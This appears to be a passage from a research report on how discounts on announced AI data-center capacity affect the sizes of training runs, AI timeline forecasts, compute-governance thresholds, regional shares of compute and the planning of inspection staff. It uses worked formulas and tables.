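Meta used a smaller share of its compute for Llama 4 Behemoth, its largest disclosed training run of 2025. It trained the model on 32,000 H100s and never released it. Meta had built a cluster of 100,000 H100s, and its AI lab had the equivalent of about 248,000 H100s at the end of 2024. The run therefore used about 13% of the lab's compute, or between 7% and 26% across Epoch AI's range of estimates for the lab's total.

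OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could have performed about 8×10^27 FLOP in 90 days at 30% utilization, enough for 16 training runs the size of Grok 4's. The size of the largest known run is therefore weak evidence of how much compute the largest lab had.

The next table applies the shares for Grok 4 and Behemoth to a hypothetical fleet of 12 GW of IT power at the end of 2027. It assumes 1,200 H100e per megawatt, about the figure for GB200s, and a 90-day run at 30% utilization.

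| Pledged capacity that is running | 13% of the fleet in one run | 46% of the fleet in one run |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8.6×10^27 FLOP | 3.1×10^28 FLOP |
| 75% | 6.5×10^27 FLOP | 2.3×10^28 FLOP |
| 50% | 4.3×10^27 FLOP | 1.5×10^28 FLOP |

Discounting announced capacity by 50% for construction halves the estimated training run, but switching from xAI's share of capacity used to Meta's cuts it by a factor of 3.5. A lab that received half of its pledged capacity and used 46% of it could train a larger model than one that received all of its pledged capacity and used 13%. Newer chips would raise all six figures by the same proportion.

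A lab can increase the share of its compute used for frontier training within weeks by delaying experiments or limiting customers' use. Forecasters should therefore give a range for this share rather than assume last year's figure still holds.

### Training across several sites

The maximum share of a lab's compute that one training run can use depends on whether the lab can link its sites. At the end of 2025, Abilene had 15% of OpenAI's compute and the Indiana campus had about 39% of Anthropic's. In early 2025, Colossus 1 had about 85% of xAI's. Restricting each run to one campus would hardly have affected xAI but would have excluded most of OpenAI's compute.

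This limit is probably not why known training runs were small. Abilene's 255,000 H100 equivalents could have performed about 1.2×10^27 FLOP in 90 days, more than twice the compute used to train Grok 4. The limit would matter more in a forecast that assumes a lab will use half of its fleet to train one model.

Linking sites also changes which delays matter. The five data centers in Anthropic's program each have between 168 and 430 MW of IT power. If the largest, Meridian Arc, were late, a run across the other four could still use 998 MW, more than twice Meridian Arc's capacity. A forecaster who expects linked training should discount the total for all five sites, while one who expects a single-campus run should use that campus's schedule, because early completion elsewhere would not help the run.

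A lab may not be able to use its whole fleet for one training run, even with a fast network. About half of Anthropic's power at the end of 2025 went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips and the rest to Google and Nvidia chips. Running one training job across different kinds of chips is harder than running it on identical ones, so Anthropic may prefer to train on one kind and use the others to run experiments and serve customers.

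## What a wrong discount does to timeline estimates

Timeline models forecast when AI will reach a given level of capability, and most of them include compute. Discounting announced capacity too little makes the forecast date too early, and discounting it too much makes it too late. The error from a single shortfall is usually small. Under common assumptions, having half the expected compute delays a milestone by about three months. But a lasting drop in compute growth can delay one by years.

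### How timeline models use compute

The simplest timeline models count only training compute. They calculate effective compute by multiplying training compute by algorithmic efficiency, which measures how much less compute newer methods need for the same result. The forecast date is when effective compute reaches the amount a capability requires. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors, for example, estimated that amount from the human brain. In these models, a late data center affects the forecast only if it makes a training run smaller or later.

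Other models include the compute that researchers use for experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that experiments are the bottleneck for algorithmic progress, so a shortage of chips also slows the search for better methods.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the AI Futures Project's model. According to a reader's summary posted below the article, the model splits compute in fixed percentages among training, experiments and AI systems that write code. Coding labor and experiment compute together determine how many ideas a lab can test. The lab's skill at choosing ideas, or research taste, determines how much it learns from each test. The results raise software efficiency, which multiplies training compute. Since August 2026, the model has also required a training run before software improvements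 take effect. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this change makes very fast progress less likely.

Epoch AI's economic model, *GATE* (2025), uses compute both to train AI systems and to run them. The model calculates the amount of compute from investors' choices about how much to build, with adjustment costs that make it expensive to expand quickly. A forecaster therefore can't enter a discount directly, and would probably have to represent construction delays by raising those costs.

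### What happens in the models when compute grows more slowly

In AI 2027, Dean projected that the leading developer's compute would grow 3.4-fold a year, with the world's stock growing 2.25-fold and the developer's share of it 1.5-fold. The AI Futures Project's later model uses slower growth. With every parameter at its median, a "superhuman coder", an AI that outperforms a lab's best programmers, arrives in January 2027 in the old model and in December 2031 in the new one.

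The developers attribute about one of those five years to slower growth in the leading lab's compute and workforce. Another came from including experiment compute, which the old model left out by treating labor as the only input to software progress. Two more came from a smaller estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can fully automate coding, and the last came from changes to other parameters. Compute therefore explains at most two years of the change.

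In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February 2026 that AI progress was moving at about 65% of the pace in AI 2027. At that pace, the transition from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. When they also allowed for slower growth in training compute and staff, the transition shifted to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, roughly six months to a year later.

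Whitfill and colleagues find much longer delays. They measure capability by time horizon, the length of software task (in human working time) that an AI agent can complete with a given reliability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the 50% time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Since compute also grew at a steady rate over those years, Whitfill and colleagues derive that the two growth rates are proportional, so halving compute growth would also halve growth in the time horizon.

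The forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections for compute through 2030, then assumes growth continues at the 2029–2030 rate. Compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. This slowdown delays the projected date when AI can complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, the same milestone comes seven years later than it otherwise would. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown begins.

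The 2033 date already looks late. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead shortened their estimates of the current doubling time to between 4 and 4.5 months (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). With faster progress before 2028, less remains for the slowdown to delay.

### A one-time shortfall

A short formula gives the delay from a single shortfall. It assumes that capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, so each doubling adds about the same amount. If training compute grows at a continuous rate g_c per year and efficiency at g_a, effective compute after t years is

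E(t) = E(0) × e^((g_c + g_a) × t)

A lab with only a fraction h of the expected training compute has h × E(t). It catches up with the original level after d years, when growth has made up for the missing fraction:

h × e^((g_c + g_a) × d) = 1

d = ln(1/h) / (g_c + g_a)

Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows fivefold a year, so g_c is ln 5, or 1.61. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* says models become about three times cheaper to develop each year, so g_a is ln 3, or 1.10. A 50% shortfall puts the lab one doubling of effective compute behind, which at these rates is a delay of 0.69 ÷ 2.71 = 0.26 years, or about three months.

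Suppose a forecaster takes 30% off a lab's expected 100 units of compute when the right discount was 60%. The forecaster expects 70 units and the lab gets 40, so h is 0.57 and the milestone arrives two and a half months later than forecast. If the two discounts are reversed, it arrives two and a half months early. The delay depends on the ratio of actual to expected compute, so using 80% when the right discount is 90% makes the forecast three months too early, while using 10% when it is 20% makes it about two weeks too early. These discounts apply to all the lab's training compute, including chips already running, so an error that affects only new sites shifts the date less.

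The efficiency rate is the least certain input. Whitfill and colleagues estimate 3.5-fold a year, but their 95% interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold. A 50% shortfall causes a delay of 3.7 months at the low end of that range and 1.6 months at the high end. The growth of training compute is better known. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* estimates it at four to five times a year, and using four instead of five adds only about a week to the delay.

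Whitfill and colleagues' experiments on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, provide a partial check. Models within a family use nearly the same methods but different amounts of compute. Time horizon rose with roughly the 0.45 power of training compute, so halving the compute would shorten the horizon by 27%. That is 3.2 months of progress if the horizon doubles every seven months, or 1.8 months if it doubles every four. The evidence comes from only two families, and the gains appeared to level off somewhat for the largest models.

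If all training compute arrives late by the same interval, then by the formula capability slips by g_c ÷ (g_c + g_a), or about 60%, of the hardware delay, because efficiency keeps improving in the meantime. If every campus opened three months late, capability would be about 1.8 months late.

### A lasting slowdown

Suppose instead that training compute grows threefold a year instead of fivefold, while efficiency still triples. A 1,000-fold gain in effective compute would have taken

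ln(1,000) / (ln 5 + ln 3) = 2.6 years

and now takes

ln(1,000) / (ln 3 + ln 3) = 3.1 years

The delay is about seven months. When the lab reaches the milestone, it has a fifth of the training compute that the faster path would have provided by then. A million-fold gain takes twice as long on both paths, so the delay doubles to 14 months. A one-time halving would cause a three-month delay in both cases.

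A forecaster can mistake slower growth for a series of ordinary shortfalls. If a lab has 80% of the expected compute after one year, 64% after two and 51% after three, its compute is growing fourfold a year instead of fivefold. The 1,000-fold gain then takes 2.8 years, almost three months longer than planned. A forecaster who assumes that compute will stay 20% below expectations, as it was in the first year, will overestimate it by more each year.

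### When efficiency gains need compute

These results assume that efficiency triples every year even if researchers have fewer chips for experiments. Whitfill and colleagues instead assume that in the long run efficiency grows only in proportion to experiment compute. If all of a lab's compute stays at half the expected level, its efficiency then gradually falls behind too, so the delay approaches the time compute alone needs to double, ln(1/h)/g_c.

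| Share of expected compute | Delay if efficiency keeps tripling | Long-run delay if efficiency depends on compute |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5 months | 0.8 months |
| 75% | 1.3 months | 2.1 months |
| 50% | 3.1 months | 5.2 months |
| 25% | 6.1 months | 10.3 months |

The difference is larger for a lasting slowdown. If compute growth falls from fivefold to threefold, a 1,000-fold gain takes 3.1 years if efficiency growth holds steady and 3.7 years if it slows in proportion. The slower efficiency growth doubles the delay to 14 months.

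Research depends on staff as well as experiments, so the true delay probably lies between the two columns. But adding staff to Whitfill and colleagues' model changes the result only slightly. By their rough calculation, halving the growth of compute would still cut growth in the time horizon by about 45%, compared with 50% when experiments are the only input. Diminishing returns to training compute would make the delays longer. When Whitfill and colleagues fitted a curve that allows for this, the delay to week-long tasks rose from two years to seven.

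In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a policy proposal from the AI Futures Project, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that limiting capabilities research to 15% of a company's compute from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the rapid progress expected once AI automates AI research, by about a year. In their illustrative example, a company spends 64% of its compute on this research before the limit, so the limit leaves 23% of the original research compute. For that cut, the formula gives a delay of about 6 months if efficiency keeps tripling and 11 months if efficiency growth depends on compute. Their estimate is closer to the second figure, which fits a model in which research needs chips, although actual shares could differ a lot from the example.

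### Moving chips from customers to research

How much a late data center delays new capabilities also depends on whether the lab cuts compute for customers or for research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. In this model, extra compute for safety research delays new capabilities if it is taken from capability research, but not if it is taken from customers.

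Suppose a lab expected 1 million H100e for the year and planned to use 500,000 for customers, 450,000 for experiments and an average of 50,000 for final training runs. These are roughly the proportions estimated earlier for OpenAI. If only half of the chips arrive, the lab can still do all the planned training, but it has 450,000 H100e left for customers and experiments together instead of the planned 950,000. To run all the planned experiments as well, it would have to stop serving customers and lose the revenue that helps pay for more chips.

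A lab can therefore protect its largest training run from quite a severe shortfall, but it can't protect all of its research. If a milestone depends on one run in the next few months, the delay could be close to zero. The resulting slowdown in algorithmic progress matters more for milestones several years away.

### When AI does the research

AI that speeds up research changes the growth rates in the formula. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone would account for a 1.7-fold speedup. If effective compute grew 1.7 times as fast as in the earlier example, catching up from a 50% shortfall would take 1.8 months instead of three.

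But AI systems that do research also need chips. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that compute matters more as AI improves, because more compute allows both more AI researchers and more experiments to run in parallel. A compute shortage could therefore slow research more once AI does some of the work than it would have when people did all of it.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

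labor^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

If R&D compute halves while labor stays the same, progress slows by 27%. If most of the labor is AI and the compute shortage halves the labor too, progress slows by 50%. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more compute for their experiments. After allowing for this, he attributes less than half of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. If he is right, announced capacity matters more to a forecast, because some of the speedup that METR credited to AI depends on continued growth in R&D compute.

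For milestones in the next year or two, other disagreements still matter more than the discount. A 50% error in the compute forecast would shift their dates by a few months. In August 2026, Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland used the same model but gave median dates more than two years apart for an AI that could replace a lab's human programmers: November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030. By November, all the project's forecasters thought a superhuman AI researcher, which could fully automate AI research, would probably arrive in 2027 if developers did not deliberately slow down. Lifland and colleagues named METR's report as the largest single reason.

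### Why a six-week delay might cost three days

In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes chief executive Dario Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

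The AI Futures Project's modeling gives a much smaller effect on capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2–3 days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic postponed a pretraining run but did not stop R&D, so its researchers can keep improving their methods and use what they find in the run that starts in January.

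Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) argue in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that algorithmic improvements would accumulate while a limit on pretraining kept companies from using them, so a company could catch up quickly once the limit ended. They also think existing pretrained models may be good enough for later stages of training to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If so, the most important work could continue without a new pretraining run.

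The shortfall formula would give about 25 days if all training compute were permanently six weeks late. Anthropic's delay affects only one run, and later ones may still start on time. Anthropic also still has all its chips and can use them for experiments. A lab whose new campus opens six weeks late can't use that campus's chips in the meantime, so 2–3 days is probably too low an estimate for a construction delay of the same length.

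Delays that affect every new model set timelines back much more. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for AI research, and Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same project's model and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. Gould and Bostock consider even these effects small, because researchers could keep working with a model only slightly behind the newest one.

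These waits restrict the use of models, not the supply of chips, so a forecaster cannot convert them directly into a discount. But they suggest that lead times that lengthen for every generation of hardware are a bigger concern than one late campus.

### Build limits around 2030

In several forecasts, compute growth slows toward 2030. Epoch AI expects longer lead times for data centers and chip factories to slow growth, and the AI Futures Project names possible limits on chip production, investment and energy. The Europe 2031 group's forecast of power capacity, combined with the gains in chip efficiency that Dean assumes, implies that compute will grow only about 1.6-fold a year by 2031.

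How much this would slow progress depends on whether algorithmic progress also slows. If a lab's training compute grew 1.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency still tripled annually, a 1,000-fold gain in effective compute would take about 4.4 years, compared with 2.6 at the recent rate. If efficiency gains slowed in proportion to compute growth, it would take about nine years. Whitfill and colleagues project long delays because they assume something like this second case. They note that their model rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves itself faster and faster without more hardware, and that their results would not apply if one began.

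Forecasters who put more weight on algorithms can cite the AI Futures Model, in which most progress toward general AI comes from software in the majority of simulations. They can also cite *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), which compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. The two had about the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capabilities and o3 scored 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries.

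The comparison of GPT-4o and o3 is better evidence against forecasting from pretraining alone than against the importance of compute. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage, which also needs chips. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic indicated in early 2025 that they could not keep expanding reinforcement learning at the same rate. Once reinforcement learning accounts for most of a lab's training compute, further growth depends on new hardware again.

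The two views differ less over the next year than over the next decade. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, it will run mostly on hardware that is already installed or nearly finished, so the discount on capacity due in 2029 won't affect its arrival date. If it has not arrived by 2028, construction delays will matter much more, particularly if efficiency gains turn out to need more chips.

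## What a wrong discount does to compute-governance assumptions

Compute governance means rules that use chips, data centers or training compute to decide which AI projects a government oversees. Such rules depend on assumptions about how many models will be large enough to fall under them, which countries will host the chips, and how many data centers inspectors must cover. A wrong discount barely changes the forecast number of models above today's legal thresholds, but it can easily halve the share of compute a forecaster expects in Europe or the Gulf.

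### Models above a legal threshold

The EU AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP of training compute to identify models that pose "systemic risks". California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act both use 10^26. The table shows the hardware a developer needs to reach each threshold in a 90-day run at 30% utilization.

| Training compute (FLOP) | H100e needed | IT power with GB200 chips |
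|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 2,200 | 2 MW |
| 10^26 | 22,000 | 18 MW |
| 10^27 | 220,000 | 180 MW |
| 10^28 | 2.2 million | 1.8 GW |

OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents (H100e) at the end of 2025, roughly 80 times the 22,000 needed for a 10^26 FLOP training run. Delays to new data center campuses therefore won't keep the leading labs below current legal thresholds. The number of models above 10^26 FLOP depends more on how many developers can get 22,000 H100e and choose to use them on one model.

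Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, and 235 by 2030. A model counts as notable if it is state of the art, highly cited or historically important. The paper first estimates the largest training run of each year from trends in hardware spending, performance per dollar and run length, which together continue the past growth rate of 4.6 times a year. It then uses the spread of model sizes since 2010 to estimate how many other models will come close to the largest.

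None of these steps requires a list of pledged data centers, because past growth already reflects the usual delays. Epoch AI's researchers used announced plans only to help choose a plausible range. Their conservative scenario, in which developers finish the clusters under construction but then stop increasing their spending, gives about 10 models by 2027 and 61 by 2030. Their aggressive scenario gives 80 and 528. The researchers lowered the median scenario's largest cluster in 2030 from $300 billion to $200 billion because the total power demand looked too high. A forecaster who cut the median again for power shortages would partly be counting the same constraint twice.

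The known count is well below the 10 models above 10^26 projected for the start of 2026. Epoch AI's list of 33 models above 10^25, whose newest entries are from mid-2025, includes only two above 10^26, Grok-3 (4.6×10^26) and Claude Opus 4 (a speculative 1.5×10^26). Grok 4, released soon afterward, brings the count to three.

The count of three is a minimum because developers disclose little about their training compute. The list has no figure for OpenAI's o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so GPT-4.5, estimated at 6.4×10^25, could be above the threshold. The true number has probably risen a lot since mid-2025, but outsiders can't use the public count to check the projection of 30.

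The legal count may also differ from Epoch AI's, which treats a base model and later versions trained from it as one model. EU guidelines treat a modified model as separate if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. California counts compute from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward its threshold, so a model can cross it after its first release.

### What halved compute does to the count

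Suppose every training run used half the compute that the projection assumes. With growth of 4.6 times a year, the largest run would reach any given size later by

ln 2 / ln 4.6 = 0.45 years

or about five and a half months. A developer that had expected to cross 10^26 in January 2027 would cross it in June. The delay would be seven months if training runs grew only as fast as the world's total AI compute, which doubles every seven months, as Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. It would be nine months at the rate You found for new capacity.

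The same shift can be applied to Epoch AI's projection by taking each count from five and a half months earlier and allowing for 18% annual growth in the number of notable models. This gives roughly 20 models instead of 30 at the start of 2027, and roughly 200 instead of 235 in 2030. The scenarios for 2027 already differ by a factor of eight, so a regulator deciding how many reviewers to hire would learn more by asking smaller developers about their plans than by refining the discount on large campuses.

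The discount matters more for higher compute thresholds. A 10^28 FLOP training run would have needed more than OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025. Epoch AI projects the first such model in 2027 under the aggressive scenario, 2028 under the median and 2029 under the conservative.

A wrong discount affects proposals to raise thresholds over time so that they keep covering only the largest models. If a law raised its threshold 4.6-fold each year and training compute grew only threefold, the threshold would be 3.6 times too high after three years and might cover almost no models. A threshold set at 10% of the largest known training run would avoid this error. It would cover about 11 new models in 2030 in Epoch AI's median scenario. But developers would have to disclose their training compute, and a company could not know in advance whether its next model would be covered.

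### Regional shares

Europe 2031 forecasts 373 GW of AI capacity worldwide in 2031, with Europe's share growing from about 2 GW at the end of 2026 to almost 21 GW in 2031. The European figures are based on a list of existing and announced AI data centers of at least 10 MW, and on the assumption that companies and governments will mostly complete the announced ones. In the forecast, the United States has a little under 70% of the world's capacity in 2031, China about 15%, and other countries outside Europe about 11%.

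The group acknowledges that some announced projects will fail, but argues that its list omits sites that are secret, unannounced or missing from public sources, so the errors partly cancel. Europe's figures give some evidence of missing sites. If world capacity grows 2.2-fold in 2026, as the group expects, Europe's expected 2 GW would be only 3% of the total at the end of the year, compared with the group's estimate of about 5% now. But there is no evidence that the two errors are similar in size. If half of the 19 GW of additions failed, unlisted projects would have to supply 9.5 GW to make up the loss, nearly five times the capacity expected in Europe.

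The next table discounts the additions in Europe after 2026 and the large pledges that the group lists for other countries. These include 5 GW in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), 3.5 GW in Saudi Arabia and 5 GW in India, out of almost 24 GW in total. The calculation keeps the world total fixed, because the group thinks chip supply limits it, and assumes the United States receives the chips that other regions can't use.

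| Discount | Europe, 2031 | UAE and Saudi Arabia | India | US share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 GW (5.6%) | 8.5 GW (2.3%) | 5 GW (1.3%) | 68% |
| 30% | 15.3 GW (4.1%) | 6.0 GW (1.6%) | 3.5 GW (0.9%) | 72% |
| 50% | 11.5 GW (3.1%) | 4.3 GW (1.1%) | 2.5 GW (0.7%) | 74% |
| 70% | 7.7 GW (2.1%) | 2.6 GW (0.7%) | 1.5 GW (0.4%) | 76% |

A 50% discount nearly halves Europe's share but raises the US share by only six percentage points. Policies that assume most AI compute will be in the United States therefore remain sound across the whole range of discounts, but a European plan that relies on having 5% of the world's compute does not.

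These changes occur because the discount applies only outside the United States. If every region completed the same fraction of its plans, the shares would stay about the same. Forecasting regional shares therefore requires knowing how much project failure rates differ between regions, which the US tallies discussed earlier can't show.

The group expects Europe's share to peak at 8% in 2028. A one-year delay could remove much of that peak, even if most of the late projects were running by 2031. The discount hardly matters for the end of 2026, because if Europe started the year with 1.5 GW, even a 70% discount on the remaining 0.5 GW would leave it with 1.65 GW.

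### Evidence on who builds faster

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) estimates how long AI data centers take from approval to first operation in ten countries. The UAE is fastest at about 22 months, followed by the United States at 24. Most of the others take between two and three years, and Germany is slowest. The UAE figure leaves out possible delays from the war in Iran, and all the estimates are uncertain because projects within a country vary widely.

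This supports a smaller discount for the Gulf than for Europe, at least before the war. It is weaker evidence about a 5 GW pledge, because the estimates cover only the time to first operation.

In June 2025, the European Commission had 76 nonbinding expressions of interest in its AI "gigafactories", large computing sites that it plans to support. A year later, nobody had begun building one. A forecaster should treat these proposals like other early announcements, assigning them a low probability of completion and almost no capacity in the next two years.

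Phillips-Robins and colleagues also find that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together seem to have less compute than Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which had roughly 670,000 H100e in mid-2026. A 5 percent share of the 20 million H100e sold worldwide by the end of 2025 would be 1 million. Both figures could be right if much of Europe's compute is in smaller or unreported sites, which would support the Europe 2031 group's point about omissions.

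Capacity can also move between regions. In the Carnegie model, a one-year delay costs a 100 MW US data center about $543 million over its lifetime, more than if electricity prices doubled. The delay would also move the United States from first to fifth in the model's ranking, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. A developer facing a long wait has a strong reason to build elsewhere, so a project cancelled in one country could go ahead in another without being announced.

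*Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin, 2026) finds that low power prices give energy-rich developing countries only a weak advantage. Hardware costs about the same everywhere, so production costs differ by only 12–20% across the 85 countries in the model. Modest problems with regulation, financing or trust can cancel that difference. This is a reason to lower the completion probability of pledges that rely mainly on cheap electricity, although the model doesn't show by how much.

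The Europe 2031 group expects the rest of the world to stay ahead of Europe even if its largest projects are riskier than Europe's. The 24 GW of named pledges alone would not guarantee this, since a discount about 11 percentage points larger than Europe's would erase their lead. But the group forecasts 41 GW for the rest of the world (11% of 373 GW), so it expects another 17 GW from other projects. If those open, the rest of the world stays ahead even with a 70% discount on the named pledges and no discount on Europe.

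### China and the limits of pledge lists

Forecasters know much less about planned capacity in China. The Federal Reserve (2026) left China out of its chart of planned AI clusters through 2030 because of limited information. A forecaster who added up the clusters in a chart like that would count no new capacity in China, and no discount could correct the error.

China's current share also depends on the measure. According to Epoch AI, China had 15% of the performance of known AI clusters in May 2025. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that China has about 10% of the compute installed since 2022, including chips made in China. The Europe 2031 group puts China at about 11% of the world's AI power capacity but only 5% of its compute in H100 equivalents, because Chinese chips do less work per watt. A compute rule based on the group's forecast that China will have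 15% of AI power capacity in 2031 could therefore overstate China's computing capacity by a factor of about two.

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, runs the equivalent of 81,000 H100s (H100e), with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the compute at Colossus 2, although Horinger is probably one of China's largest AI data centers. It provides about 480 H100e per megawatt of IT power, compared with about 1,210 for GB200s.

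Counting buildings would give a much higher figure. One of the campus's three zones has nearly identical buildings but too few cooling towers for dense AI servers, so Cottier and Bye exclude it. The cooling equipment on the four AI buildings could support 286 MW, but Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* multiplies such capacity by a reported rack occupancy rate of about 76%. It forecasts 216 MW once the fourth building opens in December and 351 MW in early 2028. An unconfirmed report says the campus will eventually have 50 buildings, which would need 2.7 GW at the average size of the first four.

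Other Chinese capacity may become known only late. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* describes a site of roughly 1 GW that could start partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028. The information came from people familiar with the project, not from DeepSeek. If the gigawatt is IT power and the chips are as efficient as those at Horinger, the site would have about 480,000 H100e, less than half what a GB200 site of the same power would provide.

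Some chips leave no construction record. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz finds this $3.2 billion gap consistent with smuggling (*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*). At $24,000 to $48,000 per H100, including servers and networking, that sum would buy about 67,000 to 133,000 H100s. Their compute could exceed Horinger's, and Epoch AI's estimates of Chinese-owned compute exclude smuggled chips.

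Chip supply is probably the main limit on China's share. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei produces about 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia. A forecaster should therefore start with the chips China can make or import and use its data-center plans mainly to judge where those chips will go.

### How many sites inspectors would have to cover

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set one of the few site thresholds that a government has used. It required companies to report the location and computing power of any cluster in a single data center that could perform 10^20 operations per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. At 8-bit precision, the threshold equals about 50,000 H100e, which would need 73 MW with H100s or 42 MW with GB200s. As chips improve, a fixed threshold covers smaller buildings, including many that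 satellite trackers would have trouble finding.

A site's status can be unclear even when the threshold looks exact. Cottier and Bye's interval for Horinger extends both above and below 50,000 H100e. The site's status also depends on the numerical precision used. Horinger's estimated 1.6×10^20 operations per second at 8-bit precision would probably be about 0.8×10^20 at 16-bit, which is below the threshold.

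World compute limits the number of sites above the threshold. Epoch AI's 86 tracked sites held an estimated 44% of the total in September 2026. If about 33 million H100e were running then, as the earlier extrapolation of chip sales implies, the remaining sites had about 18.5 million. That is enough for at most 370 data centers of 50,000 H100e, so inspectors would have had to cover no more than about 450 sites worldwide. The real number was probably much lower, because some untracked sites are large and some tracked sites are below the threshold.

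If chip sales keep growing as they have, the ceiling on all sites will be 3.2 times as high at the end of 2027 as it was in September. If half of the chips due in 2027 came into use late, it would still be 2.3 times as high. Either way, a regulator would need many more inspectors.

The monitoring threshold affects the workload far more than the discount does. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extreme risks from AI, published a draft treaty that would require monitoring of every cluster above 16 H100e. In principle, 33 million H100e could make up two million such clusters. Governments could not enforce such a rule from a list of construction projects, so they would have to trace chips from the factory or the importer.

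A high site threshold could also miss data centers that can train models above the legal thresholds. A data center just below 50,000 H100e could complete a 10^26 run in about 39 days at 30% utilization, and a developer could split a larger run between several such sites. A reporting rule would have to start at about 22,000 H100e to cover every site that could train a 10^26 model in 90 days.

Small regional shares can be misleading for the same reason. After a 70% discount, the UAE and Saudi Arabia would together have 2.6 GW in 2031, only 0.7% of the world's capacity. But if all of that were IT power used to run GB200s, the chips could complete a 10^28 run in about 63 days. An agreement meant to cover all such runs would still need to include both countries.

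### The regulator's two errors

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench ineffective rules, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. A regulator that discounts announced capacity too little can end up with inspectors for data centers that are never built, and if it discounts too much, a large training run can be under way before it has anyone qualified to inspect the site.

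Discounting too much and discounting too little are rarely equally harmful, so a regulator usually shouldn't plan for the average forecast. Suppose 20 sites are announced, each has a 50% chance of opening on time, and the regulator needs one inspection team for each open site. If an idle team is as bad as an uninspected site, the regulator should prepare 10 teams. If an uninspected site is nine times as bad, the regulator should prepare enough teams to have at least a 90% chance of covering every site that opens.

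That takes 13 teams if the projects are independent and 18 if they share the transformer risk from the earlier example. A forecaster should discount the 20 pledges by 50% in both cases, but the regulator should discount them by only 35% in the first case and 10% in the second.

Planning inspection staff for high growth is safer than writing a specific growth forecast into law. If growth is slower than forecast, a government can delay hiring or give inspectors other work, but it may need years to amend a legal threshold. Rules designed around gigawatt campuses could also fail if those campuses never open and labs link smaller sites instead.

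A regulator could avoid some of this cost by hiring when construction starts rather than when a campus is announced. Gigawatt campuses usually take at least two years to build, so this would work for a regulator that can train a team in one year. It would still need some spare teams for unusually fast projects like Colossus 1.

Rented capacity gives even less warning. Anthropic's deal for Colossus 1 gave it enough extra compute to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about a week. Inspectors watching only for new buildings would have missed the change, so a reporting rule would also have to cover large leases.
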